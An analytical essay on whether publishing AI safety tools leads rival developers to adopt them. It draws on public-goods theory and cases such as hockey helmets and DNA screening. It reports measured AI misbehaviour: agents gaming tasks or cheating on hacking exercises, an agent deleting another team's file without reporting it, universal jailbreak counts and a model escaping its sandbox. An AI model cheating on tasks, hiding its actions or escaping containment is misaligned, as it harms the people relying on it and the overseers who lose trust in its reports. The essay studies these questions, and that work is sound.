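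History partly supports the theory. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their method trains a system on people's judgments about which of two pieces of behaviour is better, which helps when nobody can write down exactly what the system should do. They developed it with safety in mind, and almost every chatbot maker now uses some descendant of it. Few safety methods, if any, have spread further. But it also helped turn awkward text generators into assistants that people would pay for, so developers had good reason to adopt it even if no rival did.

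Safety policies spread quickly too. Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that 16 AI companies committed to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their models at a summit in Seoul the same month. A race to the top would produce this sequence, but a simpler explanation is that governments were asking for the policies. Before its own summit in November 2023, the British government had invited the leading companies to publish theirs. The same doubt applies to a more recent case. In 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence urged the rest of the industry to take similar steps.

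Amodei is more confident than his evidence warrants. He does not name the practices or the companies that copied them, and a company can become "much more interested" in a safeguard without spending anything on it. Recruits and journalists can also reward only the practices they can see, such as a published policy or an outside evaluator working in the company's offices. Hardly anyone outside a company knows what share of its traffic a monitor covers.

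Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says his theory has not changed. Yet the essay also proposes legislation, including speed limits, so he evidently does not expect a good example to be enough.

### Who uses the published tools

Downloading a tool is the weakest form of adoption. A developer that uses the tool in research learns something about its models but may release them regardless. If the developer requires a good result before release, it must fix or hold back any model that gets a bad one, and it takes on much of the burden of safety only in this case.

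Inspect has the fullest public record of use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, released it in May 2024. JJ Allaire, the founder of the software company RStudio, developed it during a sabbatical, according to Husain (2025) in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*. Researchers can use it to set up repeatable multi-step tests, score the results, compare models and log everything that happened. According to AISI, a companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made tests, and over 240 people have contributed code to Inspect itself.

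Inspect addresses what is purely a knowledge-sharing problem, since no organisation had anything to gain from another's wasted effort. AISI explained that separate organisations had each written their own versions of the same tests, which duplicated work and left nobody to check it. Tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) took a long time to set up, but a single command can now run them on any model.

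Organisations that tried Inspect often replaced their existing tools with it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also praises the speed of Inspect's developers, who had added many of the features Apollo requested by the next morning. METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do without help, has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect.

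But Apollo and METR do not compete with OpenAI or Google, so testing carefully does not put them behind a rival. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* named safety institutes, research organisations and academia as the users the government hoped for. Ilott and Leung wrote at the end of 2024 that "some of the leading AI developers" used Inspect, and AISI later counted "companies" among the users of its tools, but neither gave names. AISI's documentation shows how anyone with an account can run Inspect on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it does not show that those companies use Inspect themselves.

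The clearest sign of a developer's interest in Inspect is that Anthropic built its own testing tool, Petri, on top of it. Inspect's success shows that people will adopt a good free tool, but it provides little evidence about whether companies will adopt one from a competitor, because Inspect's publisher is a public institute with no models to sell.

Petri, which Anthropic published in October 2025, is a better test of that. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as a company's AI assistant finding evidence of fraud. One language model then plays the people and software in that situation over a many-turn conversation with the model under test. Another reads the conversation and scores the tested model for deception, flattery and other bad behaviour. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models, including some of its rivals', using 111 such situations, and has used this kind of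 automated audit in the safety reports on its own releases. The early outside users it named were AISI and researchers in two training programmes. Anthropic's ability to run Petri on a competitor's model is again no evidence that the competitor uses it.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying this was worthwhile because there are too many ways to design a test scenario for any single team to try them all. So rivals do take an interest in one another's methods, but these two had arranged an exchange, and each knew the other was being tested too. A company that only puts a tool online has no such arrangement with its rivals.

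The early testers OpenAI named for gpt-oss-safeguard, the text-checking models described earlier, included the chat platform Discord, as well as some smaller companies and a nonprofit that specialise in online safety. The models suit platforms like Discord, which write their own rules. A large AI developer probably has classifiers already and might have no use for OpenAI's.

This last point makes any count of adopters hard to interpret. A developer may ignore a published tool because it has built a better one, and its models may be safer as a result. Another may use the tool in every research project but never delay a product because of what it finds. Better evidence would come from the system cards (safety reports) that accompany new models, and from safety policies that name a test and the result that would stop a release. The announcements of Inspect, Petri and gpt-oss-safeguard show that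 people have used the tools, but include no example of a rival holding back a model because of one.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Lists of users reveal little, but the behaviour of the models might reveal more. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the measure of success instead of doing the job properly, or does something it should not do to reach its goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

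Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. These are nine of them:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
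| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models whose developers let anyone download them scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

These rates don't reliably show which developers took safety seriously, because differences this large can arise from one release to the next at a single developer, even when no rival's tool is involved. Google has one model at 8.0% and another at 62.8%, though its researchers presumably shared what they knew about preventing cheating. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

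Part of the spread is noise. Faisal notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top of the table could easily change. But the gap between 4% and 50% is too large to be due to chance.

The choice of test also matters. In July 2026 AISI published results for five models on hacking exercises, in which Anthropic's cheated less often than OpenAI's. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the exercise or broke its rules, and it warned that its automated monitor probably missed some cases. These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because the two sets cover different models and tasks. Gray Swan's own ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against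 indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A developer that did not care about safety would be unlikely to do so well on that test.

It is also unclear whether a reliable remedy for cheating exists for developers to refuse. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested one that costs almost nothing, telling the models not to cheat. He gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks with ordinary instructions, with an instruction to solve the task legitimately, and with a sterner one that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating. The sterner wording cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

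That is a large improvement for a few lines of text, but it varied between models, even though all of them received the same instructions at the same time. Eight still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and in four the warnings made cheating more common. Models also changed their methods, searching the web less for published answers and probing the test system itself more.

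*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the July tests, describes AISI's view that cheating depends heavily on the techniques used to train a model, and not just on how capable it is. Developers publish only some of those techniques. A high cheating rate may therefore mean that a developer didn't know a rival's unpublished method, that a known method works badly on its model, or that it chose to save money. The rate alone can't show that a developer refused a known remedy. That would require evidence that the remedy was public in time, that it works on models of that kind, and that the developer left it out.

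The tracker could still help the race to the top by showing outsiders which developers they might want to reward. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), most public data about the safety of models comes from the developers' own tests, and one aim of the tracker is to help developers arrive at common standards. Gray Swan also sells private tests to developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. If Amodei is right about customers and the press, the developers at the bottom of the table now have a reason to improve, and their next models should cheat less. Their rates might fall anyway as methods get better, so it would be stronger evidence of the tracker's effect if a company fixed this fault before other faults that nobody had published.

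### Grok and a safeguard that xAI already had

The strongest evidence that a developer can leave out a safeguard it knows how to build comes from image generation. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, including minors. Users had found that they could upload a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to undress that person.

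Some relevant safeguards were already public. In March 2025 Google had released ShieldGemma 2, a free model that checks images for sexually explicit content, among other things. In April 2024 OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had signed published design principles against child abuse imagery, which the charity Thorn had drawn up with them. A filter for explicit images would not have caught everything, because many of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear. To prevent those, Grok needed to refuse certain requests about certain kinds of photographs.

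xAI turned out to be able to do this. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that the company stopped Grok from making sexualised deepfakes in the countries where they are illegal. X, the social network through which most people used Grok, had first limited image generation to paying subscribers. In January 2026 it announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothes for anyone, and that it would block the generation of such images where the law forbade them.

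xAI could switch the safeguard on in one country and leave it off in another, so neither know-how nor the price of obtaining it was the obstacle. Fear of being the only careful developer does not explain the choice either, since xAI's larger competitors already had rules against the images it blocked, though they enforced them imperfectly. The remaining explanation is that xAI stood to lose the users and attention that a permissive image generator brought in. This was a free-rider problem, which another free classifier would not have solved.

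The reaction was about as strong as supporters of a race to the top could hope for. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, French authorities raided X's offices in Paris, California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter, and American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. Some of the restrictions that followed applied to everyone, so publicity or the fear of further laws had some effect. But the block on generating images applied only in countries that had a relevant law.

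Just Security concludes that each government acted alone and none could protect people elsewhere. It also notes that xAI was not among the 16 companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Signing might not have helped much, since those commitments covered security testing, information sharing and labeling AI-made content. Still, the company that ignored its competitors' practice had also not joined their commitments.

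### Locks, helmets and DNA orders

Other fields have longer records of what happens when a safeguard is freely available. In the early 1960s the United States developed coded locks for nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, so that a thief or a rogue officer could not set one off without the code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. That December John McNaughton, the general counsel of the Defense Department, described the idea in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly for a Soviet audience.

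The obstacle to adopting locks on nuclear weapons was a lack of knowledge. A lock protects its owner from accidents and mutiny even if the enemy has none, so neither side had anything to fear from adopting locks alone. Each side also gained from the other's locks. America was safer if Soviet weapons could not go off without an order from Moscow. The Soviet Union built its own locks, but its programme was so secret that it is hard to tell how much American hints helped.

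Even so, telling a rival about a safety technology was not always enough. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that much depends on how complicated the technology is. McNaughton could convey the principle of an early lock in a speech. Later designs sat deep inside the weapon, and sharing them would have required scientists from both countries to work together closely, creating opportunities for spying. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but withheld the locks, while Pakistani officers worried that an American device might contain a hidden switch. The same limit may apply to an AI safeguard that works only with the publisher's training methods or staff.

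Ice hockey is almost the opposite case, because everybody knew about helmets and any professional could afford one. Bill Masterton of the Minnesota North Stars died in January 1968 after his bare head struck the ice, and in September 1969 a stick blow fractured the skull of Ted Green of the Boston Bruins. Most players in the National Hockey League (NHL) still played without a helmet. The economist Thomas Schelling began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with a press report on their reasons. Some admitted to vanity, some thought a helmet would make them play worse, and others feared ridicule. One player called it foolish to go without a helmet but did so "because the other guys don't", and said nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one.

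These reasons create different problems. If a helmet narrows a player's view, he gains an edge by taking his off even when everyone else wears one, which is a free-rider problem. If he objects only to being the odd one out, he will gladly wear one once enough others do, which is an assurance problem. The player who blamed the other guys seems to have faced an assurance problem, and later events suggest that many others did too. When the NHL finally made helmets compulsory in 1979, about 70% of players are thought to have been wearing one already.

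An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen without a rule. Suppose 10% of players wear a helmet whatever the others do, and the next most willing group joins once 20% of the league does. Helmet use stays at 10%. If a bad injury persuades another 10% to wear one regardless, the group waiting for 20% joins, which may be enough to bring in those waiting for 30%, and so on. A free and better helmet could also start this chain by making a few more players willing to go first, but it would not persuade a player who wanted the advantage of playing without one.

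The helmet rule applied only to players who were new to the league. Veterans could sign a waiver and play without one, and the last player to do so, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997.

DNA synthesis is closer to AI, because one careless supplier can endanger everyone. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could try to order the parts of a dangerous virus. Screening software compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who say they have about 80% of the world's capacity, have promised to screen. Other companies do not have to pay for screening software, because the Swiss foundation SecureDNA and the nonprofit IBBIS both offer it free. IBBIS's tool is called the Common Mechanism.

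Some suppliers may still not use either, and screening quality varies among those that do screen. In an authorised test reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Those 36 may include both suppliers that did no screening and suppliers whose software failed to detect the disguised fragments, and better free software would solve only the second problem.

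Cost is the main obstacle for suppliers that do not screen. When the software flags an order, someone trained in biology has to find out whether the customer is legitimate. Most flagged customers are, and a delay may send them to a less careful competitor. Synthesis has become much cheaper while that person's salary has not, so screening takes up a growing share of the price of an order. The protection goes to the public at large. A supplier might accept the expense if it knew that all its competitors did, and in that case this is an assurance problem. But it might not accept the expense even then. Either way this is a weakest-link problem, since somebody with bad intentions needs only one supplier that does not check.

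Customers could give suppliers a reason to screen. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy DNA from suppliers that screen. A supplier that refused to screen would lose customers instead of gaining them, much as Amodei hopes will happen to careless AI companies. In May 2025, before the framework had had time to show results, a presidential order called for it to be revised.

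## How can one tell a knowledge problem from one that needs an agreement?

Hockey helmets, DNA screening and locks for nuclear weapons each faced a different obstacle, and AI safety tools probably vary as much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree, warns that better tools do little by themselves to get developers to adopt good practices. But a developer deciding whether to publish a tool, or a government deciding whether to write a law, needs to know which obstacle applies in the particular case.

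Economists have studied the same difficulty among countries, which have no world government to order them to cooperate. In his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett sorted global public goods, those whose benefits reach people everywhere, into five kinds according to how countries' separate efforts combine. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, reproduced the scheme and applied it to a future in which governments build the most powerful AI. The scheme also suits companies, though they have an advantage over countries because a government can impose a rule on them, at least within one country.

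### Five ways in which efforts add up

| Kind of good | Supply depends on | Examples | Is enforcement difficult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort that anyone makes | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | Everyone's efforts added together | Slowing climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
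| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons, banning nuclear tests | Yes |
| Common standard | Countries doing the same thing | Measuring time, designing oil tankers | No, but enough countries must join |

Developing the polio vaccines was a single best effort. An American charity paid for the research behind both, and the benefit to the United States alone was worth the cost, as Barrett explains in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The rest of the world then used them too. Common standards also need little policing. Sweden moved its traffic to the right-hand side of the road in 1967 to reduce accidents with drivers from neighbouring countries, and it needs no outside pressure to keep it there.

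Aggregate effort and mutual restraint are harder because each country gains if the others cut their emissions or give up a weapon but it does not. Barrett (1999) wrote that in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, leaving the decision to each country separately is "fatal to the collective good".

A weakest-link good can pose either an assurance problem or a free-rider problem. Smallpox eradication was such a good because the disease had to disappear from every country, so one failure would have undone the whole campaign. International assistance of about $100 million eventually brought benefits of roughly $1.35 billion a year, much of it from no longer needing to vaccinate. Barrett asks what the last infected country would do once all the others had eliminated the disease. If it gains more from never vaccinating again than it spends on eliminating the disease, it will do so, and the countries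 face only an assurance problem. If it doesn't, it won't eliminate the disease, and they face a free-rider problem. Barrett concludes that coordination should have been enough for smallpox, although some poor countries needed money to do their part.

### Three questions about a safety tool

Knowing how efforts add up is therefore only half of the diagnosis. The other half concerns what each developer would do, and three questions bring it out:

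1. If every rival had the tool tomorrow, would it use it?
2. If not, would it do so when sure that the others did?
3. If still not, what would make it?

If a rival would use the tool as soon as it had it, the rival lacks only the know-how, and publication solves the problem. If it would use the tool only when sure that the others would too, it has an assurance problem, and needs evidence about them or a common starting date. If it would refuse even then, it is free-riding, and will use the tool only if its payoffs change, for example through a fine or the loss of a large customer. North and South faced these three kinds of problem as their safety cost rose.

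Barrett's scheme then shows how many rivals must agree. A single best effort needs only one willing developer, but one refusal can spoil a weakest-link good for everybody.

The answer also depends on how much of a safeguard one asks for. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the effect of halving the country's use of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Barrett calculated from its figures that the benefit to Americans would have been 65 times the cost even if no other country had done the same. The first cuts hardly needed a treaty, but each further cut cost more, and a complete ban did need one. Similarly, a developer might gladly run a light filter on its chatbot but refuse to run a strict one.

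### Interpretability methods and evaluation software

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model while it works. It is a single-best-effort problem, because one good team can find a method that everyone can use. Grace puts the technical problems of controlling AI in the same class. A model produces internal states at each step of writing an answer and normally discards them. Anthropic's recent *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* found that a probe, a small classifier that reads those states, can help detect harmful exchanges with almost no extra computation, because the model has already done most of the calculation.

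A rival has good reason to copy this method whatever other developers do, because it gets a cheaper filter. It would still have to fit the probe to its own model, since internal states differ between models. The answer would be less certain for a method that revealed a fault only a long delay could fix, because a developer might use the method and ignore the finding.

One group can write evaluation software for everyone, but developers need a common standard for using it. The evaluation tool Inspect has spread widely, but results are comparable only if developers run the same tests on their models, and for a long time they mostly did not. According to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developers described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with their last one (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)).

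Common measures of model safety are emerging without any treaty. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests with one of the company's own to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. An outside group can apply such an index to any model it can access, so developers have little say in whether their models are compared. But the index doesn't determine which score should stop a release, and developers' interests differ much more on that question.

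### A filter that became cheap

A jailbreak is a request written to make a model give an answer it should refuse. In 2025 Anthropic described filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. The filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they also increased computing use by 23.7% and raised the rate of refusals on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that the extra computing and refusals made the system less practical to deploy.

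Anthropic's researchers took three steps to reduce the computing power their filters needed. They first replaced the separate filters with one that reads the question and the answer together. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in tests by people, but took 50% more computing power. They then added a filter that needs less computing power, which screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the combined filter. Finally, they used probes of the model's internal states. The finished system adds about 1% to the computing power used and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different harmful requests.

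In 2025 a developer could reasonably have declined to use such filters unless its rivals used them too, because the filters would have made its product more expensive and more annoying. With an overhead of 1%, most of that reason is gone. Within a year, what was an assurance problem, or even a free-rider problem, may have become a knowledge-sharing problem. However, Anthropic measured the 1% on its own models, and a rival's overhead might be higher.

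Half a year after the paper appeared, some leading models still lacked filters of this quality. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, ranging from biology to hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even when experts assembled the jailbreaks.

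According to Timm and colleagues, developers could prevent these failures with methods that others have described publicly and already use in their products. FAR.AI, in its announcement, calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". The test does not fully support that claim, because it shows that a good defence is possible but not why two companies lacked one. FAR.AI also attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. A company that has read a paper describing a filter must still train one and find staff to maintain it, so it may well have the knowledge in one sense and still be a year away from using it.

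### The least protected model

When one company's filter blocks a request for help with a biological weapon, the user can try another company's model, so the public is only about as safe as the least protected model that knows enough to be useful.

FAR.AI's cost estimates illustrate this, although they cover all five areas, not just biology. An attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 for each of the other two models. An attacker who can reach all four models and wants only the cheapest jailbreak would still pay $58 if Anthropic made its model ten times harder to break. The price would rise to $278 if xAI caught up with Google, and would pass $14,000 only after both companies had caught up with the leaders.

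Real attackers do not know in advance how hard each model is to misuse. FAR.AI points out that someone who tries several models may give up or attract attention along the way, so the number of weak models matters, and a strong safeguard at one company helps even when another company has none. It helps less than it would if both had one, though, and developers know this. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* states that some of the company's measures would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

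That may be an assurance problem, but the last developer to install good safeguards is in a worse position than the last country with smallpox was. The country could stop vaccinating once the disease was gone, whereas the developer has to run its filters for as long as it runs the model. It also loses any customers who came to it because other developers refused them. On the other hand, it would bear much of the blame if a terrorist used its model. If fear of blame is the stronger motive, developers will install safeguards once the others have. If it isn't, someone has to penalize those that don't.

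Some weak links are mistakes, and information is enough to fix them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early variant of OpenAI's model with its outer layer of biological filters switched off. Unlike earlier models tested this way, the variant rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, 2026, and received updated versions on November 6. The new variant refused every such request. The versions with all their safeguards had done so from the start, so OpenAI was repairing a second line of defence, and it needed no promise from its rivals to do that.

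Grok's record is harder to interpret. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. xAI evidently could close a gap when it worked on one. It may have put biology first because the possible harm is greatest there, or because outsiders were watching it most closely. Or its remedy may not have worked in the other areas.

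Models with open weights make the link weaker still. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and some developers let anyone download them. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that such models did worst on Gray Swan's tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that users can retrain them or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Open-weight models are also getting better, and researchers say that China's embrace of them is narrowing its gap in capability with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

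Part of the problem for developers that want to release their models' weights is missing knowledge, since they have no reliable way to keep a safeguard attached. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes one attempt to address this in models of genetic sequences by altering the weights so that ordinary retraining is less effective at recovering dangerous abilities. A published method that did this well for large language models would be very valuable, because it would protect models that careful companies' filters cannot. The same paper also recommends defences outside the model, such as screening DNA orders, which work no matter which chatbot gave the advice.

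### Stolen weights and embarrassing reports

Companies that keep their model weights secret have to guard them, because a thief could run the model without its owner's filters. Barrett lists securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link good. Securing weights is similar, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy of a sufficiently capable model.

Unlike a filter against biological misuse, security protects something very valuable to the developer itself. Practically any company would use free software that kept out ordinary criminals and commercial spies. But keeping out a determined foreign intelligence service may mean that fewer researchers can work with the weights and that all of them work more slowly, while much of the benefit goes to the public. A developer could easily decide that the extra protection is pointless if a competitor has a similar model with weaker security. So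 basic security is mostly a knowledge-sharing problem, but the highest level is not. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies of the kind that include security measures (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025)). This is evidence of broad concern, but it is weak evidence of which companies would pay for the highest level.

Incident reports are another mixed case. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret and other countries lost the chance to prepare. Barrett notes in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods that China broke no legal duty by doing this, because international rules then required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The other countries lacked knowledge, but none of them could have supplied it by publishing, because only China had it,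 and China would have borne the embarrassment of sharing it.

An AI developer whose model has deceived its testers or damaged a customer's files is in much the same position. Once it publishes a report, everyone can learn from it for free, as they can from published software. But the publisher of a good tool earns credit, while a company that reports a failure may get bad press and a lawsuit. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a similar problem in preparing for AI failures generally, with benefits spread over many parties and costs concentrated on a few. Reports are an aggregate effort, because it may take dozens of them to reveal a pattern. They also need a common standard. Mengesha cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's classification of nuclear incidents, which lets people in different countries understand at once how serious an event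 is.

A free reporting form would therefore bring in some reports, but probably not the worst ones. Some companies do disclose serious failures voluntarily. FAR.AI mentions one that publicly announced that an experimental model had broken out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. More companies would presumably report if they were sure that their rivals did, since five incidents would look ordinary if competitors each admitted to about as many. A company with forty would still prefer to stay silent, and getting its reports would take a legal duty or a confidential channel that removes most of the embarrassment.

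Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers and others file plans for what they would do in various emergencies. A company could post a bond and lose it if it failed to act as promised. Mengesha also suggests that openness may help a good deal even without legal commitments. That is plausible for plans, because disclosing them embarrasses nobody, but less plausible for failures that have already happened.

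### Restraint

Avoiding training that makes a model's written reasoning less candid is a case of mutual restraint. Publication can give developers reasons to hold back, but it cannot show a developer that its rivals are holding back too.

Slowing capability research would take mutual restraint too, but developers would have to give up much more. Barrett's account of tuna fishing shows why such restraint is fragile. When the members of a fisheries agreement spare the fish, the stock recovers, which gives outsiders more reason to catch it. Likewise, the longer careful AI companies hold back, the more a rival may gain by pressing on. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers on AI safety and AI ethics, finds wide agreement that competition undermines precautions. The papers differ mainly over whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable. *The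 AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the pessimistic view that even a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to keep up its safety standards without outside enforcement.

Grace offers a partial counterexample. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although some nuclear-armed countries have fought opponents that had none. A strong taboo sustained that restraint without a court or police force to enforce it, and the taboo rested on a shared understanding of how terrible a nuclear war would be. Developers have no comparable understanding of AI. In the race models described earlier, the same firms may face an assurance problem or have no wish to slow down, depending on how dangerous they believe their work is.

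It is also unclear whether a slower pace of AI development is a public good. In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) accused Barrett of stretching his framework to cover bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, even though many people do not want such bans. He argued that the framework works best for outcomes that everyone recognises as beneficial, whatever their moral views. Hardly anybody wants a terrorist to have a biological weapon, but many people would like better AI sooner. People who think the danger is low can reject an agreement on pace without free-riding, because they do not see a slower pace as a benefit.

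The table brings the eight problems together. Where the last column mentions assurance, some developers may still hold out after they have it.

| Problem | How efforts add up | What publication supplies | What remains missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability methods | Single best effort | The method | Work to fit it to each model; a reason to act on costly findings |
| Evaluation software | Single best effort to write, common standard to use | The tests and a shared yardstick | Agreement on which result stops a release |
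| Filters against jailbreaks | Single best effort to invent; each developer must run its own | The design, and a much lower running cost | Staff and investment; at some companies perhaps the will |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | Weakest link | Methods, tests and news of faults | Adoption by the least careful developer; a lasting safeguard for open weights |
| Security of model weights | Weakest link, with a large private benefit | Ordinary good practice | Assurance that rivals also pay for the highest level |
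| Incident reports | Aggregate effort, with a common format | Forms, categories and the lessons of reports already filed | The reports that embarrass; a duty or a confidential channel |
| Keeping written reasoning candid | Mutual restraint | Reasons to hold back | Assurance about rivals' training |
| Pace of capability research | Mutual restraint | Safety methods that make a given pace less dangerous | Agreement on the danger, binding promises and a way to check them |

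### How a problem changes class

Anthropic's filters became easier to adopt because they became cheaper. Similarly, Anomaly credits much of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, to industry having fairly cheap and effective substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, whereas substitutes for fossil fuels were expensive. Engineers who make a safeguard cheaper may therefore do more for cooperation than diplomats, which is a strong argument for publishing efficiency improvements along with the safeguards.

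The treaty also changed the payoffs directly by restricting trade in the chemicals, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. It came into force only once at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. A country lost little by staying out while there were few members, but once most of its trading partners had joined, staying out cost more than complying. In Barrett's analysis, this turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others have.

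The success of oil tanker rules depended on what governments chose to regulate. From the 1920s governments tried to limit how much oil ships could discharge when they washed out their tanks at sea, but they could not enforce the limits. In the 1970s they instead required separate tanks for oil and ballast water, which an inspector can check for in port. As more ports turned away ships without them, more owners ordered the new design, and it became cheaper to build. By late 2003 countries with almost 97% of the world's tonnage had joined the agreement.

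FAR.AI suggests that governments, which are large customers for AI, could refuse to buy models that don't meet its minimum standard for safeguards. A developer that refused good filters even when all its competitors had them might adopt them to keep a government contract. The condition would not affect companies that don't sell to governments, including developers abroad that give their weights away.

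A knowledge problem can also turn into one that needs an agreement, so a classification may be wrong a year later. The eradication of smallpox left people without immunity, and some countries have since had to pay for vaccine stockpiles in case terrorists release the virus. Attackers will learn to get past today's filters, and the next filters may need more than 1% extra computing power. More capable models also need new safeguards that nobody has yet made efficient, such as monitoring, which at OpenAI used about 20% as much computing power as the systems it monitored.

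### Motives that nobody can observe

One objection to this sorting is that it depends on what developers would do in situations that have not arisen. An outsider cannot tell whether a company lacks a safeguard because it doesn't know how to build one, because it fears being the only developer to use one, or because it gains customers by going without. Asking the company won't help much, since one that would rather not adopt the safeguard can easily say it would if its rivals did, which sounds better. People within a company may also disagree. Its security staff may be eager to use a tool that its sales staff oppose, and the company's answer may change with its chief executive.

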